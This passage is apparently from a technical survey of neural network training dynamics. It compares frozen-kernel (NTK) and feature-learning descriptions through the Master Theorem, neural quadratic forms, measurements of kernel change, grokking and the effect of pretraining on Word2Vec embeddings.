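A random variable represents a typical coordinate of each vector in the program. Applying a function to the vectors applies it to their random variables, and averages over coordinates become expected values. The random variable for a matrix product $Wx$ is the sum of a Gaussian variable and a correction. The correction is a linear combination of the random variables for earlier vectors $y$ for which the program has computed $W^\top y$. The coefficient for each $y$ is the expected derivative of the variable for $x$ with respect to the Gaussian part of the variable for $W^\top y$. These coefficients have the same role as the response functions $A$ and $B$. By the Master Theorem, the averages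 in the finite network converge to these expected values with probability 1 as the width grows.

The theorem is more general than the physics derivation because it covers finite steps and practically any architecture, as long as the nonlinear functions and their derivatives do not grow too fast. But the exact calculation soon becomes impractical. For most nonlinear functions, the expected values have no closed formula, and estimating them by sampling introduces errors that compound with each step. For polynomials, there is a closed formula, but the degree at least doubles with each step, as in the example with $\phi(z)=z^2$, so the computing time grows faster than exponentially. Yang and Hu could therefore check their nonlinear limits against networks of width 1,024 and 4,096 for only a few training steps.

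The alternating method runs in polynomial time because it allows some sampling error. With $m$ examples and $T$ time steps, it stores matrices of size $mT\times mT$ for each layer and takes on the order of $(mT)^3$ operations. For 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps, each matrix fills 4 terabytes at four bytes per entry, and the method takes on the order of $10^{18}$ operations. Training a real network of width $n=1{,}000$ on the same examples for the same number of steps takes on the order of $mn^2T$, or $10^{12}$, operations.

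Solving the theory's equations therefore takes fewer computing resources than training the network only if $n$ is much larger than $mT$. Real networks come close to the limit at moderate widths, so training one is usually an easier way to approximate it. The theory is more useful for working out which quantities matter than for replacing training.

### When a few statistics are enough

Deep linear networks need no sampling. Their signals are linear functions of Gaussian processes, so the kernels obey a set of matrix equations. With one hidden layer and training inputs whose overlap matrix $\Phi^0$ is the identity, Bordelon and Pehlevan reduce training to a single equation for the length $\Delta$ of the residual vector:

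$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt}=-2\sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2(\|\mathbf y\|-\Delta)^2}\;\Delta .$$

The feature kernel starts as the identity and changes only along the target vector $\mathbf y$, where it grows from 1 to $\sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2\|\mathbf y\|^2}$. With $\gamma_0=\|\mathbf y\|=1$, the final value is about 1.41.

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, object that the DMFT equations describe the learned features only implicitly. They obtain an explicit formula for arbitrary inputs by taking a single gradient step. If $\mathbf K_x$ is the matrix of input overlaps, the feature kernel of layer $\ell$ after the step is

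$$\mathbf K_x+\frac{\eta^2}{m^2}\,\frac{\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)}{6}\;\mathbf K_x\mathbf y\mathbf y^\top\mathbf K_x .$$

The step adds a single pattern to every layer, and its size grows roughly as the cube of the layer number $\ell$. The factor that depends on $\ell$ is 1 in the first layer and 385 in the tenth. In the four-number example, the formula gives a feature kernel of $1+0.1^2=1.01$ after one step, which equals $A^2+B^2$.

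The new feature kernel can then be used for kernel regression with a ridge penalty, which shrinks the predictions to reduce the effect of noise. This gives the old predictor multiplied by a constant of at least 1. Without the penalty, the constant is exactly 1 and the learned features make no difference. With the penalty, the learned features can reduce the error if the inputs vary strongly in one direction and the target depends on that direction. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the learned features never give a lower error than the initial kernel with the best penalty.

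Weight decay allows a different simplification, which concerns only the end of training. Take the networks from the earlier weight-decay calculation, whose output scales as $s^k$ when all the weights scale by $s$. When training with the penalty $\tfrac\gamma2\|\theta\|^2$ stops at a stationary point, $\gamma\theta=-\sum_ir_i\nabla f(x_i)$. Taking the inner product with $\nabla f(x)$, and using $\theta\cdot\nabla f(x)=kf(x)$, gives

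$$k\gamma f(x)=-\sum_ir_iK_\infty(x,x_i), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(x)=\mathbf k_\infty(x)^\top\big(\mathbf K_\infty+k\gamma I\big)^{-1}\mathbf y .$$

Bordelon and Pehlevan use this result in the infinite-width limit, where the final outputs are those of kernel regression with the final kernel $K_\infty$, however the kernel changed during training. But finding $K_\infty$ generally requires following the whole training run.

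Great depth can also simplify the statistics. At finite depth, the activations of a nonlinear network are generally not Gaussian once training has begun. According to *Tensor Programs VI* (2023), the final layer's activations become Gaussian again when the width and then the depth go to infinity, under a suitable scaling and with smooth enough nonlinearities. Their covariances across inputs and training steps then describe them completely and can be computed recursively. Some common architectures and training algorithms break this property, according to the paper.

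### Neural quadratic forms

Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, obtain a small closed description at any width by assuming small initial weights. They start from the renumbering symmetry of the neurons. Let $w_j$ be the list of all $p$ parameters of neuron $j$, both incoming and outgoing, and let $W$ be the matrix with these lists as its columns. If the network is smooth and the gradient for each neuron vanishes when that neuron's own weights are zero, then near zero weights

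$$f(x)-f_{\text{zero}}(x)=\mathrm{Tr}\big[MA(x)\big]+O(\|W\|^3), \qquad M=WW^\top=\sum_jw_jw_j^\top ,$$

where $f_{\text{zero}}$ is the output with all weights at zero. The matrix $A(x)$ depends on the architecture and the input but not on the weights.

If we drop the cubic remainder, closure takes two lines. The gradient of the output with respect to $w_j$ is $2A(x)w_j$, so one step of gradient descent multiplies every $w_j$ by the same matrix:

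$$w_j\leftarrow(I-2\eta S)\,w_j, \qquad S=\sum_i\chi_iA(x_i), \qquad M\leftarrow(I-2\eta S)\,M\,(I-2\eta S).$$

The loss derivatives $\chi_i$ depend only on $M$, so the current value of $M$ determines the next one. This holds for finite steps and random mini-batches as well as for gradient flow. If the gradient condition fails, the closed description must also include the sum of the $w_j$.

For a network with one hidden layer, one input and one output, $M$ contains the sums of $u_j^2$, $u_jv_j$ and $v_j^2$. These determine the output, the kernel and the overall balance between the layers. With more inputs and outputs, the blocks of $M$ are the same three matrices that gave a closed description of the two-layer linear network earlier. The same matrices appear because any smooth function with $\phi(0)=0$ is approximately linear near zero.

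The same form applies to convolutions, attention layers and mixtures of experts, where each channel, head or expert counts as one neuron. In an attention head, only the value and output weights appear in the quadratic form. The query and key weights, which determine where the head attends, enter only at fourth order, so at first the head averages its inputs.

If the matrices $A(x_i)$ share the same eigenvectors and $M$ starts out diagonal in that basis, its eigenvalues $z_k$ follow, for the square loss under gradient flow,

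$$\frac{dz_k}{dt}=4z_k\Big(b_k-\sum_lC_{kl}z_l\Big), \qquad b_k=\sum_iy_i\,a_k(x_i), \qquad C_{kl}=\sum_ia_k(x_i)\,a_l(x_i),$$

where $a_k(x_i)$ are the eigenvalues of $A(x_i)$. These are the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for competing species. A small $z_k$ with positive $b_k$ grows exponentially at the rate $4b_k$ until it is large enough to affect the residuals. Ignoring the competition, two modes with growth rates 1 and ½ that start at 0.01 reach 1 after times of 4.6 and 9.2. If they start at $10^{-6}$, they need 13.8 and 27.6. Smaller initial weights therefore spread the modes further apart, so the loss falls in separate steps with plateaus in between. Ziyin and colleagues also find that when many modes overlap, the steps can merge into a smooth power law in training time.

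The approximation requires small weights throughout training, as well as many neurons. Under μP the preactivations start at order 1, where tanh is already clearly curved, so the quadratic form does not describe that limit. Even when the weights start very small, the approximation can fail once learning has made them large, unless the model is exactly quadratic. The proof also excludes ReLU, which is not smooth at zero. So $M$ is best seen as the state for early training from small weights.

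### Does training reach a global minimum?

A guarantee of convergence needs less information than a prediction of the outputs. Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna study a mean-field network with one hidden layer, fixed output weights of $\pm c$ and trained input weights. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate of at least

$$c^2\lambda_{\min}\;\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\sum_{i=1}^m r_i^2\,\phi'(h_j(x_i))^2 ,$$

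where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of input overlaps and $h_j(x_i)$ is the preactivation of neuron $j$. The kernel may change a great deal, but the loss keeps falling exponentially as long as, for every example, a fixed fraction of the neurons has a slope well away from zero. They prove that this fraction cannot drop much unless the loss drops too, provided that $c$ is large enough.

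For given data bounds and eigenvalues, the required width grows only as $\log m$, whereas Huang and Yau's guarantee needed a width of about $(m/\lambda)^3$. But this result relies on the strong assumption that the inputs are linearly independent, so there can be no more examples than input dimensions. Adding a wide first layer with fixed random weights removes this restriction, but then only the middle of the three layers is trained.

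Chen, Yang and colleagues allow every layer to train, in the μP limit of a network of any fixed depth. They prove that the features of different training inputs stay linearly independent in each layer, even though they move far from their initial values. If training settles down, the last layer's weights must stop changing, which means that for a typical neuron

$$\sum_i\chi_i\,\phi(h^L(x_i))=0 .$$

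Linear independence then forces every $\chi_i$ to be zero, which for a convex loss means a global minimum.

The theorem does not prove that training converges, and it gives no rate. It assumes a smooth nonlinear activation function, such as tanh or SiLU, and it requires that no two inputs are orthogonal and that their overlaps differ in size. Random inputs from a continuous distribution meet these requirements with probability 1. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with three-layer networks, μP was the only scaling tested that kept the features both changing and diverse as the width grew. The features barely changed under the standard and NTK scalings, and they became more alike under a deep mean-field scaling.

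### Extra state and its cost

In the table, $m$ is the number of examples, $T$ the number of time steps, $d$ the input dimension and $p$ the number of parameters per neuron. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Setting | Extra state | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one hidden layer, infinite width | Weights of an equivalent small network | $(d+d_{\text{out}})^2$ numbers | $m(d+d_{\text{out}})^2$ per step |
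| Nonlinear, one hidden layer, infinite width | Distribution of each neuron's weights | A function of $d+1$ variables | $mdN$ per step with $N$ sampled neurons |
| Deep linear, infinite width | Kernels and response functions at all pairs of times | $m^2T^2$ per layer | $m^3T^3$, no sampling |
| Deep nonlinear, infinite width | The same, from sampled neurons | $m^2T^2$ per layer | $m^3T^3$ by the alternating method; at least exponential in $T$ for exact evaluation |
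| Any width, weights near zero, smooth | $M=WW^\top$ | $p^2$ | $mp^2+p^3$ per step |
| Finite deep network, for comparison | All the weights | $n^2$ per layer | $mn^2$ per layer and step |

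## How far do real networks depart from a frozen kernel?

The kernels of practical image classifiers change substantially during training from scratch. Most of the change happens in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), and the kernels keep changing more slowly afterwards. These changes usually improve accuracy, but on some tasks the initial kernel does better than the trained network.

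### How to measure kernel change

Kernel distance compares the kernel matrices $\mathbf K_s$ and $\mathbf K_t$ of the same inputs at two training times:

$$S = 1-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathbf K_s\mathbf K_t)}{\|\mathbf K_s\|\,\|\mathbf K_t\|},$$

where $\|\mathbf K\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, read as long vectors. It is zero when one matrix is a positive multiple of the other, so it ignores changes in the kernel's overall size. Dividing the distance between two nearby checkpoints by the time between them gives the kernel velocity.

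Alignment measures how well the kernel suits the targets. It is the average of $y_iK(x_i,x_j)y_j$ over all pairs of training examples, and if the outputs start at zero, it is proportional to the speed at which the square loss begins to fall. The standard guarantee for kernel regression gets weaker as the norm of the target in the kernel's function space grows. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard prove that for targets of $\pm1$, the square of this norm is at least 1 divided by the alignment. Low alignment therefore rules out a strong guarantee, though the norm can be large even when alignment is high.

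*Collective variables of neural networks* (Tovey, Krippendorf and colleagues, 2024) tracks the trace and entropy of the kernel matrix. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues and measures the kernel's overall size. The entropy is $-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the $j$th eigenvalue divided by the trace. It is high when many error patterns shrink at similar speeds and low when a few shrink much faster than the rest.

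For example, take the earlier kernel matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, and the targets $\mathbf y=(1,-1)$. We can double the matrix, or add $\mathbf y\mathbf y^\top$ to it:

| Kernel matrix | Distance from $\mathbf K_0$ | Alignment | Trace | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf K_0$ | 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.56 |
| $2\mathbf K_0$ | 0 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.56 |
| $\mathbf K_0+\mathbf y\mathbf y^\top$ | 0.24 | 1.25 | 4 | 0.66 |

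Doubling the kernel only speeds up training. Adding $\mathbf y\mathbf y^\top$ makes the error pattern along the targets decay five times as fast and doesn't change how fast the other pattern decays.

One can also test whether changes in the kernel affect accuracy by training the network normally up to a time $\tau$, replacing it with its linear approximation at $\theta_\tau$, and training that linear model to the end. The linear model's kernel stays fixed at $K_\tau$. If the linear model finishes with a higher error than the full network, then changes in the kernel after $\tau$ helped reduce the full network's error. If the errors are equal, the kernel may still have changed after $\tau$.

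### The accuracy of infinite-width kernels on images

Arora and colleagues used their exact kernels for convolutional networks to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and compared them with trained networks of the same architecture. The networks had 1,024 channels per layer and trained on the square loss. Neither method used data augmentation or batch normalisation, two standard aids to accuracy. Half of the architectures ended in global average pooling, which averages each channel over all image positions. The test accuracies were:

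| Layers | Plain network | Plain kernel | Pooling network | Pooling kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The best kernel reached 77.4% accuracy, 10 points above the previous record for a fixed kernel on this dataset and about 6 points below the best network. Without pooling, kernels outperformed networks in shallow architectures, though the three-layer network had not completely fitted its training data after 3,000 epochs. Extra depth helped these networks much more than their kernels, and at 21 layers the network was ahead by 11 points.

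These results show that a frozen kernel can classify images fairly well, but they do not measure how much the networks' kernels changed. The randomness of a finite network's initial kernel also affects accuracy. Arora and colleagues found that replacing the exact kernel with one computed from a randomly initialised finite-width network could lower accuracy by 5 points, even on the easier task of telling airplanes from cars. Comparing a finite network with its linearisation at $\theta_0$ can therefore overstate the benefit of a changing kernel, because part of the gap comes from noise in the initial kernel.

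### Fast change in the first epochs

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues measured how fast the kernel itself changed during training. Their main experiments trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The rate of change, called the kernel velocity, was high at first, fell within a few epochs, and then settled at a low but nonzero value. The same pattern appeared with a constant learning rate, so the usual lowering of the learning rate late in training can't be the only cause of the slowdown. It also appeared in a wide residual network and a simple convolutional network.

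The experimenters then linearised the network at different epochs. Linear models that started after 3 or 4 epochs had at most a third of the error of the model linearised at initialisation. Those that started between epochs 30 and 90 had roughly the same error as a network trained normally for 200 epochs. This comparison slightly favours the linear models, because the experimenters stopped each one at its lowest test error.

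Real training differs from linearised training in both its large learning rate and its changing kernel. To separate the two, Fort and colleagues also continued training the full network from each epoch at the lowest learning rate that converged within 1,000 epochs. The full network still beat the linear model when both started in the first few epochs, but not when they started later. Large steps alone therefore do not explain the early departure from a frozen kernel.

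Around the end of the fast phase, the order of mini-batches stops affecting which region of low loss the network reaches. Fort and colleagues copied a network partway through training and trained the copies on different random sequences of mini-batches. Copies made in the first two or three epochs usually ended up in separate regions, and averaging their weights gave a network with much higher error. Copies made later ended up in the same region, and averaging their weights raised the error only slightly. The kernel velocity and the error barrier between copies fell together, but this correlation does not establish that one caused the other.

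Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, looked more closely at the slow phase. They trained ResNet-20 and VGG-16, a convolutional network without skip connections, on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs with momentum and weight decay. They also trained pairs of identical networks on the same mini-batches and changed the weights of one by about $10^{-7}$ to find where the fast phase ended. A change during the fast phase led to a clearly different final network, while a later change had little effect. The transition came at around 2,500 steps for VGG-16 and between 100 and 500 steps for ResNet-20. The kernel also began to change more slowly at the transition.

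After the transition the kernel kept moving, but within limits. Zhou and colleagues measured its distance from reference kernels taken at steps 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. Each distance rose at first and then stayed nearly constant. Kernel distance depends only on the angle between two matrices, so the kernel stayed within a narrow cone around each reference. It can keep moving around the reference at the same angle, which is why its velocity can remain above zero while it gets no further away.

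Even this confined movement improved the network. When Zhou and colleagues switched from normal to linearised training and stopped at step 10,000, test accuracy was generally higher the later they switched, especially after step 2,000. This can be consistent with the finding that linear models can match full training from epoch 30 to 90 onwards, because at a common batch size of 128 images, 10,000 steps are only about 26 epochs.

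### Transformers and other architectures

Nearly all these measurements come from image classifiers. Tovey and colleagues tested a wider range of networks, including a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, that labelled parts of speech in ancient Greek text. Its kernel's trace and entropy both rose during training, while its accuracy reached 99%. Both quantities also rose in a residual image classifier and in networks that predicted properties of molecules, learned to generate handwritten digits, and learned to play Pong. In the Pong player, they jumped after about 1,000 episodes, just before it began to win.

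In smaller networks trained on handwritten digits, the entropy fell early in training and stayed low, while in larger networks it fell and then rose again. Tovey and colleagues interpret the fall as compression, in which the network treats more examples alike, and the rise as the formation of new structure. They propose the rise as a definition of deep learning. This definition goes further than the measurements support, because entropy depends only on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues, not on which error patterns the large eigenvalues belong to or whether those patterns are related to the targets.

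A change in trace or entropy is still enough to show that a kernel is not frozen. For the larger models, Tovey and colleagues estimated both from 200 random samples of 20 data points each, because the full kernel matrix would have been too large. Size is a bigger problem for language models. A model that chooses among 50,000 possible tokens has a full kernel with 2.5 billion entries for a single pair of inputs. None of the experiments above measured how far the kernel of a large language model moves during pretraining, and results from one small Greek tagger are little evidence of it.

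### Practical predictions from a frozen kernel

If real networks stayed close to the frozen-kernel regime, one could use the theory to choose better algorithms. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) tests three such uses and finds that none works as predicted.

In the kernel regime, natural gradient descent, which uses information about curvature to choose its steps, provably converges faster than ordinary gradient descent. The proof requires that the initial kernel matrix is positive definite and that the output gradients barely change within a certain distance of $\theta_0$. In experiments, networks met the first condition at modest widths but failed the second. Even a network with one hidden layer, trained on 16 artificial examples, failed it at widths up to 10 million. A ten-layer residual network on 400 CIFAR-10 images exceeded the limit on gradient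 change by many orders of magnitude, and more data made the violation worse. The guarantee therefore does not apply to these networks, but natural gradient descent may still be fast on them, since the condition is sufficient and not necessary.

Kernel theory has also been used to decide how much to explore in bandit problems, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action and learns only the reward for that action. NeuralUCB adds an uncertainty bonus, computed from the kernel, to the network's prediction of each reward. When the bonus was set according to the theory, it grew so large that the algorithm explored almost all the time and often did no better than choosing at random. Increasing the network's width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference, while a small constant multiplier on the bonus worked best. This result is weaker evidence about kernel change, because a bound with loose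 constants could lead to too much exploration even if the kernel were frozen.

The third test concerns forgetting, the loss of accuracy on old tasks when a network learns new ones. An earlier study found that wider networks forget less, and a natural explanation is that they are closer to lazy training. Consistent with this, networks with one hidden layer trained on rotated handwritten digits showed less forgetting and a smaller relative change in their weights as width grew. Wide residual networks trained briefly on sequences of image tasks also forgot less as width grew, but mainly because they had learned each task less well. When they were trained to high accuracy, greater width no longer reduced forgetting, and their weights still moved far from initialisation. Of the three tests, this one gives the most direct evidence that practical networks are not lazy, though it measures the parameters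 and not the kernel.

### What a changing kernel can buy

A changing kernel can greatly reduce the data needed when the target depends on a few unknown directions in the input. The simplest case is the single-index model, where the inputs are $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers and the target is $g(w^*\cdot x)$ for an unknown unit vector $w^*$. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier proofs that, for typical functions $g$, a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough to learn the target, while in high dimensions a fixed kernel needs unlimited data to reach arbitrary precision.

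We can derive a version of the limit on fixed kernels. If the initial output is zero, a frozen kernel trained on $m$ examples always produces a combination of the $m$ functions $K_0(x,x_i)$. These functions do not depend on $w^*$, so they have to serve for every possible direction. Take

$$g(z)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big(z+\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2}\Big),$$

which has variance 1, half from the linear part and half from the quadratic part. Now average over all directions $w^*$. The squared overlap of the normalised quadratic part with the normalised version of $\sum_k(x_k^2-1)$ is $1/d$. With any other normalised function orthogonal to that one, it averages at most $2/(d(d+2))$. Even if the kernel learns the linear part perfectly, its average squared error is therefore at least

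$$\frac12\Big(1-\frac1d-\frac{2m}{d(d+2)}\Big).$$

A fixed kernel thus needs about $d^2/4$ examples to learn half of the quadratic part. This holds for every kernel chosen before seeing the targets, including the NTK of any architecture.

A learner that adapts to the targets can first estimate the direction. The sum $\sum_i y_ix_i$ points towards $w^*$ on average, and for this $g$ the squared cosine of the angle between them is about $m/(m+2d)$. The learner can then fit a function of the inputs along that one direction, which takes few additional examples. For $d=1{,}000$, the squared errors are:

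| Examples | Lower limit for any fixed kernel | Error after estimating the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 50,000 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 250,000 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The calculation does not prove that a trained network achieves the errors in the last column, but gradient descent does find the direction. Lobo and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer, in the limit where the width, the number of examples and $d$ grow in proportion. They fix the output weights and take one large gradient step on the input weights. To leading order, this step moves the input weights of neuron $j$ by an amount proportional to $a_j\sum_iy_ix_i$, where $a_j$ is the neuron's output weight.

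They prove that the new kernel is close to

$$k_1(x,x')=k_0\big(\Gamma^{1/2}x,\;\Gamma^{1/2}x'\big),\qquad \Gamma=A\,I+B\,w^*w^{*\top},$$

where $k_0$ is the initial kernel and $A$ is close to 1. The step has the same effect on the kernel as stretching the inputs along $w^*$. For ReLU neurons, the function $w^*\cdot x$ has an eigenvalue about $(A+B)/A$ times that of a linear function in any perpendicular direction. With $B=8$, for example, it learns about nine times as fast. $B$ is of order $\eta^2/d$, so a learning rate $\eta$ of order $\sqrt d$ gives a constant-factor boost, and larger steps give a boost that grows with the dimension. The step also mixes a quadratic function of $w^*\cdot x$ into the kernel's top eigenfunction, which helps with the part of the target that the initial kernel could hardly learn.

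The kernel in this theorem depends only on the hidden-layer activations, so it is the output-weight part of the NTK. The next stage of the procedure fits only the output weights, using new examples, so this part is then the whole kernel. The proof covers a single step and requires a target with a linear part, because otherwise $\sum_iy_ix_i$ averages to zero and gives no information about the direction. In an experiment with 300 input dimensions, the test error of a trained network of width 400 approached that of the stretched kernel as the training set grew. The stretched kernel used the true $w^*$, which the network had to learn from the data.

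Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found a similar deformation in a real architecture. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 images labelled by the sign of the 500th eigenfunction of the network's initial kernel. After 100 epochs, the kernel's alignment with all of the first 1,000 eigenfunctions had grown because the output gradients had become longer. Its alignment with the 500th grew far more than the others, whose relative sizes barely changed. The kernel therefore turned mainly towards the target function, much as adding $\mathbf y\mathbf y^\top$ does in the two-example matrix.

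### Tasks on which the initial kernel does better

Turning towards the training labels speeds up learning but can hurt generalisation. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a larger residual network, on labels given by the 400th eigenfunction of its initial kernel. They compared it with two linear models, one using the initial kernel and the other the kernel of the trained network:

| Model | Test accuracy |
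|---|---|
| Linear model with the initial kernel | 92.8% |
| Full network | 64.7% |
| Linear model with the trained kernel | 57.8% |

Both the full network and the linear model with the trained kernel fitted the training labels much faster than the linear model with the initial kernel. Since the two linear models differ only in their kernels, the change in the kernel accounts for both the faster fitting and the lower accuracy. A few epochs of normal training before linearising removed most of the initial kernel's advantage in accuracy.

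This task favours the initial kernel because the labels come from that kernel's eigenfunctions. It shows that learned features do not always help, but not that lazy training would do better on ordinary images. When the labels instead separated the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, some full networks did much better than their linearisations, though mostly with larger training sets. With few examples, the parameters moved less and the linear approximation was more accurate, so lazy training can do about as well as full training when data is scarce.

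The initial kernel can still help predict which tasks will be difficult for a network. On the eigenfunction tasks, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that both full and linearised networks became less accurate as the eigenvalue got smaller. In another set of tasks, where the label depended on which side of a plane an input lay, convolutional networks were more accurate when the plane's orientation aligned well with the initial kernel. On these tasks, the full networks were clearly more accurate than the linearised ones. The initial kernel therefore ranked the tasks correctly within each family, but it did not predict the full network's accuracy or which kind of model would be more accurate.

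### Grokking

Researchers often study grokking, or delayed generalisation, with modular addition, where a network is trained on some of the sums $a+b$ modulo a prime $p$ and has to predict the others. According to several theories, the delay occurs because the network departs from kernel training late. In these theories, the network first fits the training examples with nearly fixed features that do not generalise, and then its hidden layer slowly changes until it has features that do. The earlier result on large initial weights and weight decay proves that this can happen.

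Delayed generalisation does not require a changing kernel, however. Take the linear model $f(x)=\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$, whose kernel $x\cdot x'$ never changes. Train it from zero on the inputs $(1,\,0.1)$ and $(1,\,-0.1)$, with the true coefficients both equal to 1. Under gradient flow on the square loss,

$$\beta_1=1-e^{-2t},\qquad \beta_2=1-e^{-0.02t}.$$

By $t=2$ the training loss has fallen by 99%. At the test input $(-1,\,2)$, where the true output is 1, the model's output is $-\beta_1+2\beta_2$. This stays negative until about $t=35$, so the prediction has the wrong sign long after the model has almost fitted the training data. The test input is quite unlike the training inputs, so this toy example does not explain grokking in modular addition, but it shows that a delay alone is not evidence of feature learning. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*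 (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) cites Miller and colleagues, who observed similar behaviour in linear regression and Gaussian processes.

Cullen and colleagues offer a different account, in which grokking is a move between two regions of parameter space that both fit the training data. They compare the regions by their local learning coefficient $\lambda$. Near a minimum, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest value shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, and it is smaller if many directions leave the loss almost unchanged. With enough data, Bayesian inference favours the region with the smaller $\lambda$ when the training losses are equal. They propose that training first reaches a memorising region with a high $\lambda$ and later moves to a generalising one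 with a low $\lambda$.

Their formulas for $\lambda$ do not by themselves support this order. In a network with $n$ hidden neurons and activation $\phi(z)=z^2$, $\lambda$ lies between $p(2p-1)/2$ and $pn/2$ for memorisation with frozen hidden features, and is $n(3p-1)/2$ for a typical generalising solution with learned features. With $p=53$ and $n=1{,}024$, that gives at most about 27,000 for memorisation and about 81,000 for generalisation, the reverse of the proposed order. The two values are not directly comparable, because the frozen-feature formula counts only the output weights. The generalising value would also be lower if many neurons were redundant or inactive.

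The measurements fit the account better. Cullen and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ from the training data alone. Over 100 runs with this $p$ and $n$, it rose to a peak after the network had fitted that data, then fell as validation accuracy rose sharply. They acknowledge that the theory describes which region Bayesian inference favors, not how or when gradient descent gets there.

The same runs also provide indirect evidence about the kernel. Cullen and colleagues tracked the trace of the loss's Hessian, which for the square loss equals the trace of the kernel matrix once the residuals are near zero. Their loss first subtracts the mean output over the examples, so the matching kernel is that of the centred outputs. The trace peaked before the network generalised, fell during the transition and rose again after accuracy had levelled off. The kernel was therefore changing in size while the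 training accuracy stayed the same. This is consistent with a shift to feature learning, but it does not show that the kernel was nearly frozen beforehand or that this change caused the network to generalise.

Two other explanations of grokking are compatible with a late departure from kernel training. Cullen and colleagues cite work by Nanda and colleagues, who found that a small transformer learned modular addition by building a circuit from periodic functions, and who could measure the circuit's gradual formation. Liu and colleagues related grokking to changes in the size of the weights, in tasks that included images and language. A new circuit changes the kernel, and shrinking weights can end the lazy phase. Linearising a network just after it has memorised its training data would test the kernel account more directly. If the linear model also generalised after a delay, later changes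 in the kernel would not be needed to explain grokking in that network.

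## What do the two descriptions say about pretraining and fine-tuning?

Developers usually train a large network in two stages. They pretrain it on a broad task with plenty of data, such as predicting missing words, then fine-tune it by continuing training on a narrower task, often with few examples. If the kernel keeps its random initial value through both stages, pretraining is almost useless for the second task. But a kernel frozen after pretraining can describe fine-tuning well if the kernel changes during pretraining and then stays nearly constant.

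### Why a kernel frozen at random weights gains nothing from pretraining

The simplest kind of transfer learning keeps the pretrained hidden layers fixed and replaces the output layer with a newly trained one. The new layer is linear in its weights, so what it learns depends only on the feature kernel, which for one hidden layer is the average of $\phi(u_jx)\,\phi(u_jx')$ over the neurons. Under NTK scaling, pretraining moves each activation by only about $1/\sqrt n$, so the feature kernel is unchanged at infinite width. Yang and Hu conclude that the new output layer learns only what it could have learned on top of an untrained network.

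They also prove the stronger result that, in this limit, pretraining gives no advantage even if fine-tuning updates the whole network or a new deep network replaces the output layer. We can see why for one hidden layer, where a frozen-kernel calculation needs only the initial outputs and the kernel. If the new output weights are independent Gaussian numbers, the pretrained input weights $u_j$ affect the kernel and the distribution of the initial outputs only through averages over neurons, which pretraining has not changed. Fine-tuning therefore gives the same distribution of outputs as training a new network, at every training time.

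Pretraining moves each input weight $u_j$ in proportion to the old output weight $v_j$, so the effects of these moves add up in the old output. The new output weights are unrelated to $v_j$, so the same effects mostly cancel in the new output.

Training could change the activations without changing the feature kernel, for example by only rotating them. Pretraining would then again give a new output layer no benefit. Yang and Hu rule this out for the nontrivial stable limits they classify, where the activations can change by order 1 if and only if the feature kernel can. Pretraining can therefore affect later learning in a feature-learning limit, though whether it helps depends on the tasks.

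### Word2Vec and Omniglot

Yang and Hu tested this on Word2Vec, an early language pretraining method that learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every word. Their network has one linear hidden layer. It takes the average of the words around a gap and scores candidates for the missing word. A word's embedding is its vector of hidden activations. They tested the embeddings on analogies, such as "what is to queen as man is to woman?" They added the embeddings of "queen" and "man", subtracted that of "woman", and picked the word whose embedding had the largest inner product with the result.

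The training texts came from a 2006 copy of Wikipedia. The accuracies were:

| Training text | Vocabulary | Width 256 | Width 1,024 | Infinite width, μP | Infinite width, frozen kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | 71,291 words | 41.58% | 42.56% | 43.31% | 0.0% |
| fil9 | 142,276 words | 54.24% | 55.69% | 56.45% | 0.0% |

The zeros come from a calculation. The initial embeddings of different words are unrelated random vectors, and a frozen kernel leaves them that way, so the answer is a uniform guess from the whole vocabulary. Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning* plots embeddings of American cities and states to illustrate the difference. Cities and states separate clearly in the μP limit and partly at width 64, but are mixed at random in the NTK limit.

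Word2Vec is an unusually hard case for a fixed kernel because each word has its own input coordinate, so the inputs contain no information about which words are alike. Similar photographs have similar pixels, which helps explain why the fixed kernels of Arora and colleagues classified images fairly well.

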